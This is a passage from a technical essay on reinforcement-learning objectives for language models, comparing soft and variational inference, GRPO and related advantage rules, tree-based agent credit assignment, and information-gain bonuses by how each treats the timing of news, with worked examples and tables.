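Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains where soft values come from. Attach to every step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(r/τ), where r is the reward, shifted so that it is never above zero. Then suppose that every answer is "yes" and work out which actions the agent probably took. Actions that lead to high rewards make a run of "yes" answers more likely, so this inference favours them. Working backwards from the last step gives the soft value V above, together with

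Q = r + τ log E[exp(V′/τ)]

where the average is over the possible next states. If the environment is deterministic, this reduces to Q = r + V′. If it is random, the formula is the exponential certainty equivalent with κ = 1/τ, now applied to events that the agent does not control.

Levine points out that this makes the agent risk-seeking. Suppose that an action gives a reward of 0 with probability 1% and −10 otherwise. Its average reward is −9.9, but with τ = 1 the formula values it at −4.60, so the agent would prefer it to a sure −5. The assumption of success changes the inferred odds of the environment's outcomes as well as those of the agent's actions, and here it raises the chance of the good outcome from 1% to 99.6%. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) says the method assumes that the next state will "conspire" to produce good results. Levine describes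 the agent as having some control over the environment and incurring a penalty for using it, which matches the helper that a positive κ introduced in risk-sensitive training.

The remedy is variational inference, which looks for the closest match to a target distribution within a restricted family. Here the restriction is that the environment must keep its true probabilities, so only the policy can adapt. The soft value stays the same, but the value of an action becomes

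Q = r + E[V′]

The risky action is then worth −9.9 again. The agent still takes a soft maximum over its own choices, but it takes a plain average over everything else.

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem differently. It infers a probability for each complete policy from that policy's expected return, without yes-or-no variables or an entropy bonus. Since expected return doesn't depend on when useless news arrives, changing the date of that news leaves these probabilities unchanged.

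### How the two versions treat early and late news

The timing results follow from these formulas. Suppose the agent has only one possible action at each step, so its choices don't affect the calculation. It receives a reward of either 0 or 10 at step 2, with equal probability, and learns which at either step 1 or step 2.

Without discounting, the exact version is neutral, like the nested exponential objective. This is because, in the inference view, exp(V/τ) is, up to scale, the probability that every remaining answer is "yes", and learning about an event earlier does not change its overall probability. The same is true of another goal that Fu and colleagues study, making an event happen at least once, because exact inference again computes a probability.

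Discounting can enter the exact formula in two ways. A programmer might multiply the certainty equivalent by γ:

V = r + γτ log E[exp(V′/τ)]

This is the nested exponential objective with κ = 1/τ, which is positive, so the agent prefers late news.

Levine instead treats discounting as a chance of termination. At each step the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise ends, with no further reward. Taking exponentials of the exact formula then gives

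exp(V/τ) = exp(r/τ) × (γE[exp(V′/τ)] + 1 − γ)

The right side is a linear function of the average of exp(V′/τ). Averaging before or after applying a linear function gives the same result, so the agent is neutral again.

In the variational version, the two treatments of γ agree. The agent takes a plain average over continuing and ending, which gives γE[V′] + (1 − γ) × 0 = γE[V′]. Fu and colleagues recover the ordinary discounted objective in this way. With τ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

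| | Early news | Late news | Preferred timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no discounting | 8.63 | 8.63 | neither |
| Exact, certainty equivalent multiplied by γ | 6.87 | 6.99 | late, by 0.12 |
| Exact, discounting as termination | 8.21 | 8.21 | neither |
| Variational, either treatment of γ | 4.05 | 4.05 | neither |

An agent can therefore be strongly risk-seeking and still have no preference about when it learns the outcome. In the third row, the agent is optimistic even about surviving, because the chance that the episode reaches step 2 rises from 81% to 99.7% when it assumes success. A programmer who moves γ from inside the logarithm to outside would create a timing preference, probably unintentionally.

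### News that never changes the best action

The variational agent is neutral only if the news does not affect how it chooses. Because its choices are partly random, news can affect them even when the best action is always the same.

Suppose that action A is worth 1, and action B is worth −0.5 or 0.5 with equal odds. A is better in both cases, so an agent that always takes the best action would pay nothing to learn B's value. With τ = 1, the soft agent has these values:

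| | Chance of taking B | Average reward | Entropy | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 27% | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| Learns that B is worth −0.5 | 18% | 0.726 | 0.475 | 1.201 |
| Learns that B is worth 0.5 | 38% | 0.811 | 0.663 | 1.474 |
| Average with news | 28% | 0.769 | 0.569 | 1.338 |

The news is worth 1.338 − 1.313, or about 0.024. Without it, the agent takes B equally often whether B is worth 0.5 or −0.5. The news lets the agent take B more often in the first case and less often in the second, which raises the average reward by 0.038 and lowers the average entropy by 0.013.

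The proof that free news cannot hurt an expected-utility agent also applies here, because the soft value is also convex in the agent's probabilities. But softness does not always make news more valuable. If B is worth 0 or 2 instead, an agent that always takes the best action gains 0.5 from the news, because it can switch to B when B is worth 2. The soft agent gains only 0.12, because it often takes the worse action even when it knows which action is worse.

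The 0.024 is a real incentive, because the objective scores an agent higher if it looks at B's value first. But it exists only because the agent sometimes takes B. If the agent always took A, it would earn a reward of 1 whether or not it looked, which is more than the 0.769 it averages when it looks. The incentive is better described as an artefact of random choice than as a drive to learn. It is not a timing preference either, because looking first would not raise the score if the probabilities of A and B were fixed in advance.

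The incentive is also weak. If the agent uses the same soft rule to decide whether to look, and looking is free, it looks 50.6% of the time. The value of the news depends on the temperature:

| τ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the news | 0.0003 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.015 |

At low temperatures the agent almost never takes B, and at high temperatures B's value has little effect on its choice. A KL penalty can shrink the value of the news further. With β = 1 and a reference model that takes B 1% of the time, the news is worth about 0.0005.

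Without the entropy bonus, an agent can still have an incentive to look while it is learning. Its choices are still somewhat random during that time, and if they respond to the news as in the table, looking raises its average reward by 0.038. Ordinary reward training would then reinforce looking until the agent learned to take A every time.

Exact inference gives a very different answer. Without discounting, the soft value is

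log(e + ½e^−0.5 + ½e^0.5) ≈ 1.347

with or without the news, because adding over actions and averaging over B's two values give the same total in either order. The same holds for news that would change the best action. In the shop example, an agent that expects the coin to favour it has no need to see the coin. With τ = 10, it would accept the offer 95% of the time without looking. So exact inference removes the value of useful information as well as the timing preference, unless the agent has a reference policy that itself responds to the news.

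Some planning methods ignore information for the simpler reason that they suit an agent that cannot use it. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) analyses one such method, marginal MAP inference, which is optimal for an agent that commits to its actions in advance. Active inference, a related framework, instead scores plans by their expected free energy, which includes an explicit reward for learning.

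### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

When a language model writes a single answer, the only randomness is in its choice of tokens. Each token is just added to the text, so the exact and variational versions agree. They differ when the model works as an agent, because it cannot predict exactly what a tool will return or what a user will reply.

In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Li and colleagues (2026) write out the variational version of the soft equations for this case, with a plain average over the next states. They describe reward with a KL penalty as the common core of the popular algorithms PPO and GRPO, the latter of which scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. *Advantage Matching* (2026) writes the discounted form as a plain average over complete trajectories, with γ applied to both the rewards and the penalties. None of these objectives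 puts the environment's randomness inside an exponential, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer that news it cannot use arrive early or late.

Actual training only approximates these objectives, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Training programs estimate the KL penalty from sampled text, and Shah and colleagues show that some common estimators, including GRPO's usual penalty term, push the model in the wrong direction on average. Another estimator has no effect on average when added directly to the training loss. In their experiments on mathematics problems, an unbiased version produced better models, including on science questions outside the training task. These errors distort the penalty on the model's own tokens but do not affect the average over tool outputs, so there is no obvious way for them to produce a timing preference.

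Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty:

| | Use of the KL penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* (2025) | removed, "as a common practice" | allows larger changes, with no sign of over-optimisation or instability |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) | corrected for bias, with a strength that varies by subject | a weak penalty, or none, can work better in subjects such as mathematics |
| *Scaling Up RL* (2025) | kept, with regular resets of the reference model | steadier training and more varied output |

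*Scaling Up RL* argues that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to keep the penalty. Without it, the best policy is degenerate, because reward alone gives the model no incentive to keep any variety beyond the highest-scoring answers.

Many methods without an explicit penalty use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Oh and colleagues prove that clipping implies a small KL divergence from the reference model if it keeps every probability close to the reference model's, which is a demanding condition. In the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, which changes during training, so many small updates could still add up to a large change.

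Evidence on the entropy bonus is mixed. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that the standard bonus brings little benefit to language models, which have an enormous number of possible responses and very few good ones. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) suggests that a uniform bonus also adds randomness to the nearly certain tokens that make up most of a model's reasoning, as well as to the few tokens where the reasoning could branch. An adaptive bonus may do better. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a bonus that kept entropy near its level before training led to higher scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, than training without a bonus.

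The KL divergence has a larger role in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes training specialist models with GRPO and then merging them into one model by distillation. This replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for the previous version. The merged model generates its own text and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists would give to each token. The loss is a weighted sum of KL divergences from the specialists, with no reward term. Each divergence is a plain average over the model's own text, so this stage adds no timing preference of its own. The merged model could still copy one that a specialist had acquired earlier.

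## Grouped sampling in language-model training

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties change the training objective by adding terms to the reward. The rule that turns rewards into updates can also change the objective, and some rules now common for language models do so in a way that affects preferences over when uncertainty resolves.

A program can check the answers to many problems in mathematics and programming. To train a model on such problems, a developer picks a prompt from a fixed collection and samples a group of responses from the model. The program scores each response 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the better responses more likely, by an amount that depends on a weight called the advantage. The oldest rule, REINFORCE, uses the score as the advantage. Later rules subtract the group's average score, so wrong responses become less likely.

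GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, also divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO became popular after DeepSeek-R1's release in early 2025, and that developers have since extended it to agents. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the average score. GRPO estimates that average from the group instead, which saves a lot of computation.

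### The objective behind each rule

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what these rules maximise. Let p be the chance that the model answers a given prompt correctly. With scores of 0 or 1, each rule climbs an objective of the form

J = average over prompts of h(p)

where h is an increasing function that depends on the choice of advantage. REINFORCE gives h(p) = p. Rejection sampling, which discards the wrong responses and trains equally on the correct ones, gives a function close to log p. GRPO gives one close to arcsin √p.

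The GRPO result takes a few lines. Let R be a response's score, π the probability the model gives that response, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Suppose the group is so large that its average and standard deviation equal the true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). Since ∇π = π∇log π, and ∇log π averages to zero,

∇p = E[R ∇log π] = E[(R − p) ∇log π]

Dividing by the standard deviation gives

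E[ (R − p)/√(p(1 − p)) × ∇log π ] = ∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The left side is GRPO's average update. The last step holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The factor of 2 only changes the size of the steps. The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and assumes the responses come from the current model.

The derivative of h is the weight that training puts on a small improvement in p. For GRPO it is 2 when p is 0.5 and 3.3 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, so very hard and very easy prompts count for more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces a known "difficulty bias" in GRPO to this derivative. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, returns to h(p) = p.

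### The prompt and the response as two stages of chance

From Davis and Recht's formula, we derive a reading of J as the value of a two-stage gamble. The choice of prompt determines p, and the sampled response then determines success or failure. The uncertainty that the prompt settles resolves early, and the rest resolves late, when the response is sampled.

Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time on each of two collections of prompts. In the first, every prompt has p = 0.3. In the second, half of the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.5, so seeing the prompt already gives some information about the result. By Jensen's inequality, the first collection scores higher if h is concave, which amounts to a preference for late resolution, and the second scores higher if h is convex, which amounts to a preference for early resolution. The function h corresponds to the aggregator W in the Kreps–Porteus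 formula, where the same rule holds.

The function arcsin √p is concave below 0.5 and convex above it, so GRPO's preference switches at 0.5. If we scale h to run from 0 to 1, the scores are:

Chances of 0.1 or 0.5: ½(0.205 + 0.5) = 0.352, against 0.369 for a sure 0.3

Chances of 0.5 or 0.9: ½(0.5 + 0.795) = 0.648, against 0.631 for a sure 0.7

These figures assume very large groups. Davis and Recht also give a formula for groups of any size. With eight responses per prompt, it gives 0.309 against 0.320 for the first comparison, so the gap shrinks from 0.017 to 0.011. With two or three responses, h is exactly a straight line and the preference disappears.

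*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MaxRL, which divides by the number of correct responses, whereas REINFORCE divides by the number sampled. As the number of responses per prompt grows, MaxRL's objective moves from p towards log p. On the two-stage reading, sampling more responses therefore strengthens the preference for late resolution.

### Pass@k training and RS-GRPO

Developers often let a model try a problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) shows how to train on pass@k directly. Chen and colleagues adjust GRPO's advantages to suit pass@k. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) works backwards from those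 advantages and finds that, with large groups, Chen and colleagues' method maximises (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k).

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use an exponential certainty equivalent with a positive coefficient β. Their method, RS-GRPO, maximises the average over prompts of

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

When scores are 0 or 1, this equals (1/β) log(1 − p + p exp(β)), which is concave in p.

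The table compares the methods for k = 4 and β = 2. The middle columns give the known probability of success that has the same score as the two-stage gamble under each objective.

| Method | h(p) | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.9 | Preferred timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, Dr. GRPO | p | 0.300 | 0.700 | neither |
| Rejection sampling (approximately) | log p | 0.224 | 0.671 | late |
| GRPO (approximately) | 2 arcsin √p | 0.276 | 0.724 | late below 0.5, early above |
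| Direct pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)⁴ | 0.226 | 0.579 | late |
| Chen and colleagues' pass@k | ½ arcsin √(1 − (1 − p)⁴) | 0.249 | 0.638 | late |
| RS-GRPO | ½ log(1 − p + p exp(2)) | 0.254 | 0.676 | late |

For GRPO, the timing premium in these examples is 0.024 in either direction, or about two percentage points of success.

The pass@k entries need a different interpretation from the others. If a user actually makes four attempts, all four share whatever the prompt has settled, but the uncertainty left for the responses is drawn afresh each time. At least one attempt succeeds 76% of the time when p is 0.3, but only 64% of the time on average when p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Leaving the uncertainty to the responses therefore gets the user more solved problems, which is a gain from hedging, like the gain from tossing a fresh coin for each payment. An objective has a pure timing preference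 only if it applies the same curve when the user will see a single response.

RS-GRPO takes a plain average over prompts and a certainty equivalent over responses, so its risk coefficient is zero for early uncertainty and β for late uncertainty. The resulting preference over when uncertainty resolves does not depend on discounting, unlike that of the nested exponential objective. Applying the same certainty equivalent to prompts would make RS-GRPO neutral about timing.

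Jiang and colleagues chose the formula to encourage exploration. A pretrained model usually concentrates on a few kinds of solution, and training on average reward can leave it stuck there. They illustrate this with a choice among 100 actions, where the model initially favours an action with a reward of 0.6 although another has a reward of 1. The model's reward stayed at 0.6 when it was trained on average reward, but it found the better action when trained with β of 4 or more.

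They then trained five language models on mathematics problems. RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by about four percentage points on average over GRPO, and raised single-attempt accuracy by about two points for three of the models. In one comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RS-GRPO scored 28.6% on single attempts and 48.3% on pass@32, while a direct pass@k method scored 26.2% and 51.0%. RS-GRPO also made success more even across prompts, as a concave h should. About 8% of prompts went from never solved under GRPO to solved up to 40% of the time under RS-GRPO, while 3% went the other way. Some prompts that GRPO always solved were solved slightly less reliably.

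Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that multiplying GRPO's update by 1 − p, which gives less weight to easy prompts, changes h to arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). They find this effectively equivalent to the prioritised sampling used for the Kimi 1.5 model. The new h has derivative √((1 − p)/p), which falls as p rises, so h is concave everywhere and the preference for early resolution above p = 0.5 disappears.

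*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that the choice of prompts has a similar effect. Including each prompt with probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) would cancel GRPO's extra weight on easy and hard prompts and return the objective to h(p) = p.

### Why ordinary prompts create no incentive

A model does not choose its prompts, so although training can change p, its probability of answering correctly, on each prompt, the model cannot shift uncertainty from the response to the prompt. Davis and Recht note that with a single question, every increasing function h of p ranks models in the same order. With many questions and a flexible enough model, every h has the same optimum, a model that always answers correctly. They see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself, and compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers.

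Real models fall short of that optimum, so h does affect what they learn. Prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this to explain why training on pass@k can lower single-attempt accuracy. A KL penalty also keeps the model away from the common optimum. For pass@k with such a penalty, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* shows that the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each correct response by exp(1/β_eff), where β_eff is the penalty's effective strength on that prompt, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Setting the gradient to zero for a general h gives β_eff = β/h′(p), where β is now the penalty's coefficient and h′ is the derivative of h. The model therefore moves furthest from the reference where h is steep.

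h may have a large practical effect. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL beat GRPO in every setting tested and was up to 20 times more efficient when the model could make repeated attempts at a problem.

These results concern how a model divides its ability among prompts. If it can reach a success rate of either 0.3 on each of two prompts or 0.1 on one and 0.5 on the other, a concave h favours the even split. That choice changes which problems the model can solve, but it doesn't involve any action that brings news forward or delays it.

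An incentive over timing requires two further conditions. An earlier action by the model must determine the state from which the trainer samples a group, and the trainer must credit that action with the group's h(p) instead of p. Suppose an agent's task succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent can first run a diagnostic that reveals whether the chance is 10% or 50% but doesn't help with the task. If the trainer samples a group after this step and credits the step with GRPO's scaled h, running the diagnostic scores 0.352 on average and skipping it scores 0.369, so training would discourage the diagnostic. If the task succeeds 70% of the time and the diagnostic reveals whether the chance is 50% or 90%, training would encourage it. An agent trained this way would tend to check on work that is likely to succeed and avoid checking on work that is likely to fail.

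### Agents and groups that start partway through a task

Ordinary GRPO does not meet these conditions when developers apply it to agents. Each group consists of complete attempts at the same task, and every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. The relevant p is the chance of success from the start. Running a diagnostic partway through an attempt leaves this p unchanged if the result cannot improve later choices, so the objective neither rewards nor penalizes it.

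*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises GRPO for lacking a value function, without which it cannot pass the value of a later state back to the action that led there. The same limitation helps guard against preferences over when uncertainty resolves, because GRPO can't pass back a curved later value either.

Newer methods compare actions partway through a task to find out which steps helped. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds states that recur across attempts, such as the same page of search results in an online shop. It groups the actions taken from each such state and scores each action by the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it in that attempt, minus the group's average. It then adds this to the usual score for the whole attempt. On ALFWorld,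 a set of simulated household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded about 86% of the time when trained with GiGPO, compared with 72.8% with GRPO.

The model's earlier actions determine which states recur, so GiGPO meets the first condition. It fails the second because an action that leads to a later group receives credit for the rewards that followed, not for that group's h(p). In the example, running the diagnostic and skipping it both lead to success 30% of the time, so they receive the same credit on average.

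*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that GiGPO's comparisons are biased when two attempts reach the same state with different histories. For example, one agent may have seen a good diagnostic result and another a bad one. If GiGPO groups them together, it credits the first agent's next action with success that the good result had already made likely. This error affects actions taken after the result, but does not by itself reward getting the result early.

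Tree-based methods create the shared states deliberately. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents Tree-GRPO, which samples several complete attempts, picks random steps within them, and has the model continue again from each one. It then compares the final results both within each tree and across all trees. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, the average score on questions that need several searches rose from 31.8 under GRPO to 36.8, and the average number of actions per question rose from 2.4 to 3.0. The extra searches were probably useful, since accuracy rose too, but the experiment did not test whether the agents would also seek information they could not use.

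The methods from 2026 that build on these ideas also pass later results back as averages:

- *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) scores an action by the average final reward over the branches below it.
- *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the discounted results within each group of matching states, and credits an action with the difference between the two groups it connects.
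- *RTPO* (2026) compares continuations from one shared state, using the expected later return.
- *SIPO* (2026), which trains search agents, aims to maximise expected reward and combines the rewards from later branches into a value for each step.
- *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) adds a comparison with running averages of past rewards for the same task and type of task.

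None of these descriptions includes a step that replaces a later group's average with a curved function of it.

Dividing by the standard deviation can still let a weak timing preference into a tree-based method. We can show this with a small case based on Tree-GRPO's formula. Suppose there are two trees, one starting with action A and the other with action B. The trainer branches each tree right after its first step, which gives four endings in all. Both actions lead to success with probability p. After A, a tool immediately reveals whether the attempt will succeed, so A's two endings always match. After B, nothing is known yet, so its two endings are independent. Adding up the standardised scores of A's two endings and averaging over all possible results gives

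Average credit for A = (4/√3 − 2) × p(1 − p)(2p − 1) ≈ 0.31 × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is −0.026 when p is 0.3 and +0.026 when p is 0.7, and B receives the opposite amount. Training would slightly discourage early news when success is unlikely and slightly encourage it when success is likely, as in GRPO's curve. The comparison within each tree adds nothing, because the scores of two endings that share a first action cancel.

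The effect is small compared with the advantages of individual endings, which are between 0.6 and 1.7 in size whenever the four results differ. It also weakens if the trainer branches at a different point. It arises because early news makes the endings correlated, which changes the standard deviation. Without division by the standard deviation, the average credit is exactly zero for every p.

Removing the division seems to do little harm. Feng and colleagues trained GiGPO agents with and without it. With the 7-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld was 90.8% with the division and 90.2% without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, success was 72.8% with and 75.2% without.

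## Rewards for learning itself

In the objectives described so far, any preference about when uncertainty resolves was a side effect of something else, such as caution or the way a program scales rewards. Some developers reward learning on purpose by adding an information bonus, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never discover what leads to that reward.

### Surprise and information gain

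The simplest bonus of this kind, often called curiosity, is the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next, so worse predictions earn larger rewards. This bonus is easy to compute and works well when the errors come from ignorance, but it fails when they come from chance. An agent cannot learn to predict the tosses of a fair coin, for example, so its reward for watching them does not shrink with experience.

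Information gain rewards an agent for changes in its beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain as the entropy of those beliefs before an observation minus their entropy afterwards.

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is knowledge, show how much the choice of learning reward affects what an agent seeks. Each agent assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible and forecasts observations by averaging the environments' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes three versions. The Square and Shannon agents seek observations they forecast to be unlikely, while the KL agent maximises expected information gain. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that all three differ from a reward-maximising agent of the same design only in their utility functions.

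Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, with equal odds. It expects heads with probability ¾ on the first toss. The average rewards for one toss are:

| What the agent knows | Square (minus the probability) | Shannon (minus the log probability) | KL (information gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin may be fair or two-headed | −0.63 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| The coin is fair | −0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
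| The coin has two heads | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents earn the most reward per flip once they know that the coin is fair and have nothing left to learn. With γ = 0.9, watching a fair coin forever is worth 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.9 to the Shannon agent. The KL agent can earn at most 0.69 from this coin, the entropy of its initial beliefs about it. *AIXIjs* reports that, in general, the Square and Shannon agents explore optimally in the long run if the environment is deterministic, but a rich enough source of noise can stop them exploring anything else. The KL agent explores optimally in the long run in both deterministic and random environments.

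Animals do not seem to seek maximum noise either. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no rewards. Two buttons made a puppet appear with different amounts of spatial noise, and the monkeys shifted their choices towards the intermediate level.

Computing information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible environment, so practical agents estimate it. Information gain also doesn't reflect how much a fact matters to the agent's reward, so a coin that decides whether the agent receives 100 or nothing has the same entropy as a coin that decides nothing. As a compromise, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an agent called BayesExp that normally maximises reward but switches to seeking information for a while when the expected information gain exceeds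 a threshold.

### Why a discounted bonus favours early news

The link to timing is derived here from the definition of information gain. Let H_t be the agent's uncertainty at step t, measured as entropy. At each step the agent earns H_t − H_{t+1}, and it discounts these bonuses as it would any other reward:

Σ_{t≥0} γ^t (H_t − H_{t+1}) = Σ_{t≥0} γ^t H_t − Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) H_t

= H_0 − (1 − γ) Σ_{t≥1} γ^(t−1) H_t

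The first line splits the sum and renumbers the second part. The second line takes out H_0 and collects the remaining terms. The agent starts with a reward for everything it could learn, then loses (1 − γ)H_t, suitably discounted, for every later step it remains uncertain. It therefore prefers to learn sooner, even if it cannot use the information.

For a fair coin, H_0 is 0.69. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is 0.69 if the coin lands by step 1 and 0.62 if it lands at step 2, so the timing premium is 0.07 times the weight of the bonus. With γ = 0.99, learning the result at step 100 instead of step 1 lowers the bonus from 0.69 to 0.26. Partial news also raises the expected bonus, because on average it lowers the entropy of a fixed unknown fact.

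Without discounting, the total reward for an episode that ends at step T is H_0 − H_T. This depends only on how much the agent learns, so the agent is neutral about when it learns. A designer who keeps discounting can remove the timing preference by setting the reward at each step to H_t − γH_{t+1}. In an episode that never ends, these discounted rewards add up to H_0 whatever the agent learns, so they give faster feedback but no lasting reason to seek information.

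A Kreps–Porteus agent would give up nothing to learn the result of a coin flip early if the result had no consequences, but the bonus is the same for any fair coin. The agent's observations determine its beliefs, so the bonus is a reward that depends on its history, like the fixed reward for seeing the coin early, and is just as compatible with maximising expected reward.

### Utility from beliefs

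A penalty for each uncertain step resembles anxiety, which the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy modelled in their 2001 theory of anticipatory feelings. A person's utility in this theory depends on what they expect as well as what finally happens. In a simple version, someone who believes a good outcome has probability p gets utility v(p) while waiting. Early news replaces v(p) with the average of v over the beliefs the news might produce. By Jensen's inequality, the person wants the news if v is convex and would rather wait if v is concave.

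The information bonus corresponds to v(p) = −H(p), which is convex. Hope might be better modeled by v(p) = √p. With even odds, a hopeful person gets √½ ≈ 0.71 from waiting without news and only ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 from waiting with it, so they would rather not know. Utility from beliefs can therefore produce a preference for or against early news, while a discounted entropy bonus can only produce a preference for it.

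### Expected free energy

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both minimise a quantity called free energy. Its agents have no separate reward. Their goals are a probability distribution over observations, in which more desirable observations have higher probability.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, set out the quantity that these agents minimise when they plan. For one future step it is

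G = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x))]

Here o is the observation, p̃ is the desired distribution, and x is the hidden state of the world. Q(x) is what the agent expects to believe about x before the observation, and Q(x | o) is what it will believe afterwards. The first term, called extrinsic or pragmatic, is low when the agent expects to see what it wants. The second, called epistemic, is the expected information gain. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents this as a unification, since G reduces to information gain without the preferences and to expected utility without the intrinsic value of information.

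Advocates of active inference argue that the epistemic term follows from the theory. They reason that an agent that minimises free energy now should expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose plans with low free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues reply that extending the present-day formula to the future gives a quantity other than G, which they call the free energy of the future, and that G equals this quantity minus the information gain. In their view the epistemic term is there "by construction", though they do not dispute that it is useful.

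They also propose an alternative, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants. This measure keeps the epistemic term but also favours states in which observations are hard to predict.

A small example, worked out here from their formulas, shows how the three quantities differ. The desired distribution gives probability 0.3 to seeing food and 0.2 each to a red lamp and a green lamp. The agent can go to the food, to a lamp whose colour reveals a hidden fact with two equally likely answers, or to a lamp that changes colour at random. It picks the lowest score:

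| | Expected free energy | Free energy of the future | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Informative lamp | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Random lamp | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.92 |

An agent using expected free energy passes up the food to learn the fact and ignores the random lamp. An agent using the free energy of the future takes the food. If its beliefs are accurate, the information terms in this quantity cancel and leave only the pragmatic term, so the agent is indifferent to information, although Millidge and colleagues describe the quantity as discouraging exploration. The alternative does not distinguish between the two lamps, so the agent is again somewhat attracted to noise.

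G is an undiscounted sum over future steps, so by the bonus identity it should be neutral to timing. But the usual simplification treats each future step separately, so the agent ignores what it will have learned at earlier steps. It therefore prefers early news that stays in view. If a coin's result appears at step 1 and stays on display until step 5, the agent counts the same 0.69 five times, but it counts it only once if the result first appears at step 5.

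Estimating the epistemic term can also cause problems. *Scaling active inference* (2019) estimates part of it from the distances between neighbouring samples. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) shows that a widely used form of the term can become strongly negative, although true expected information gain is never negative. Maximising this form then no longer promotes exploration.

### Information bonuses for language models

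Developers have tried many exploration bonuses on language models since 2025. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for responses it finds surprising and for disagreement among several estimates of a response's value. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists others, including scores for responses with new meanings and random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy a fixed random network and its copying error measures how unfamiliar an input is. These bonuses mostly reward unusual answers and have little to do with when the model learns a fact about the world.

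Bonuses for agents that ask questions or search are closer to information gain. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small Qwen3 models to play 20 Questions. After each answer, the program measures the probability b that the model gives to the secret word. The reward for a turn is

outcome reward + λ × max(log b_t − log b_{t−1}, 0) + penalties for extra turns, repetition and bad formatting

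The success rates on unseen words were:

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Reward for the outcome | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| With the information bonus | 24.80% | 33.72% |

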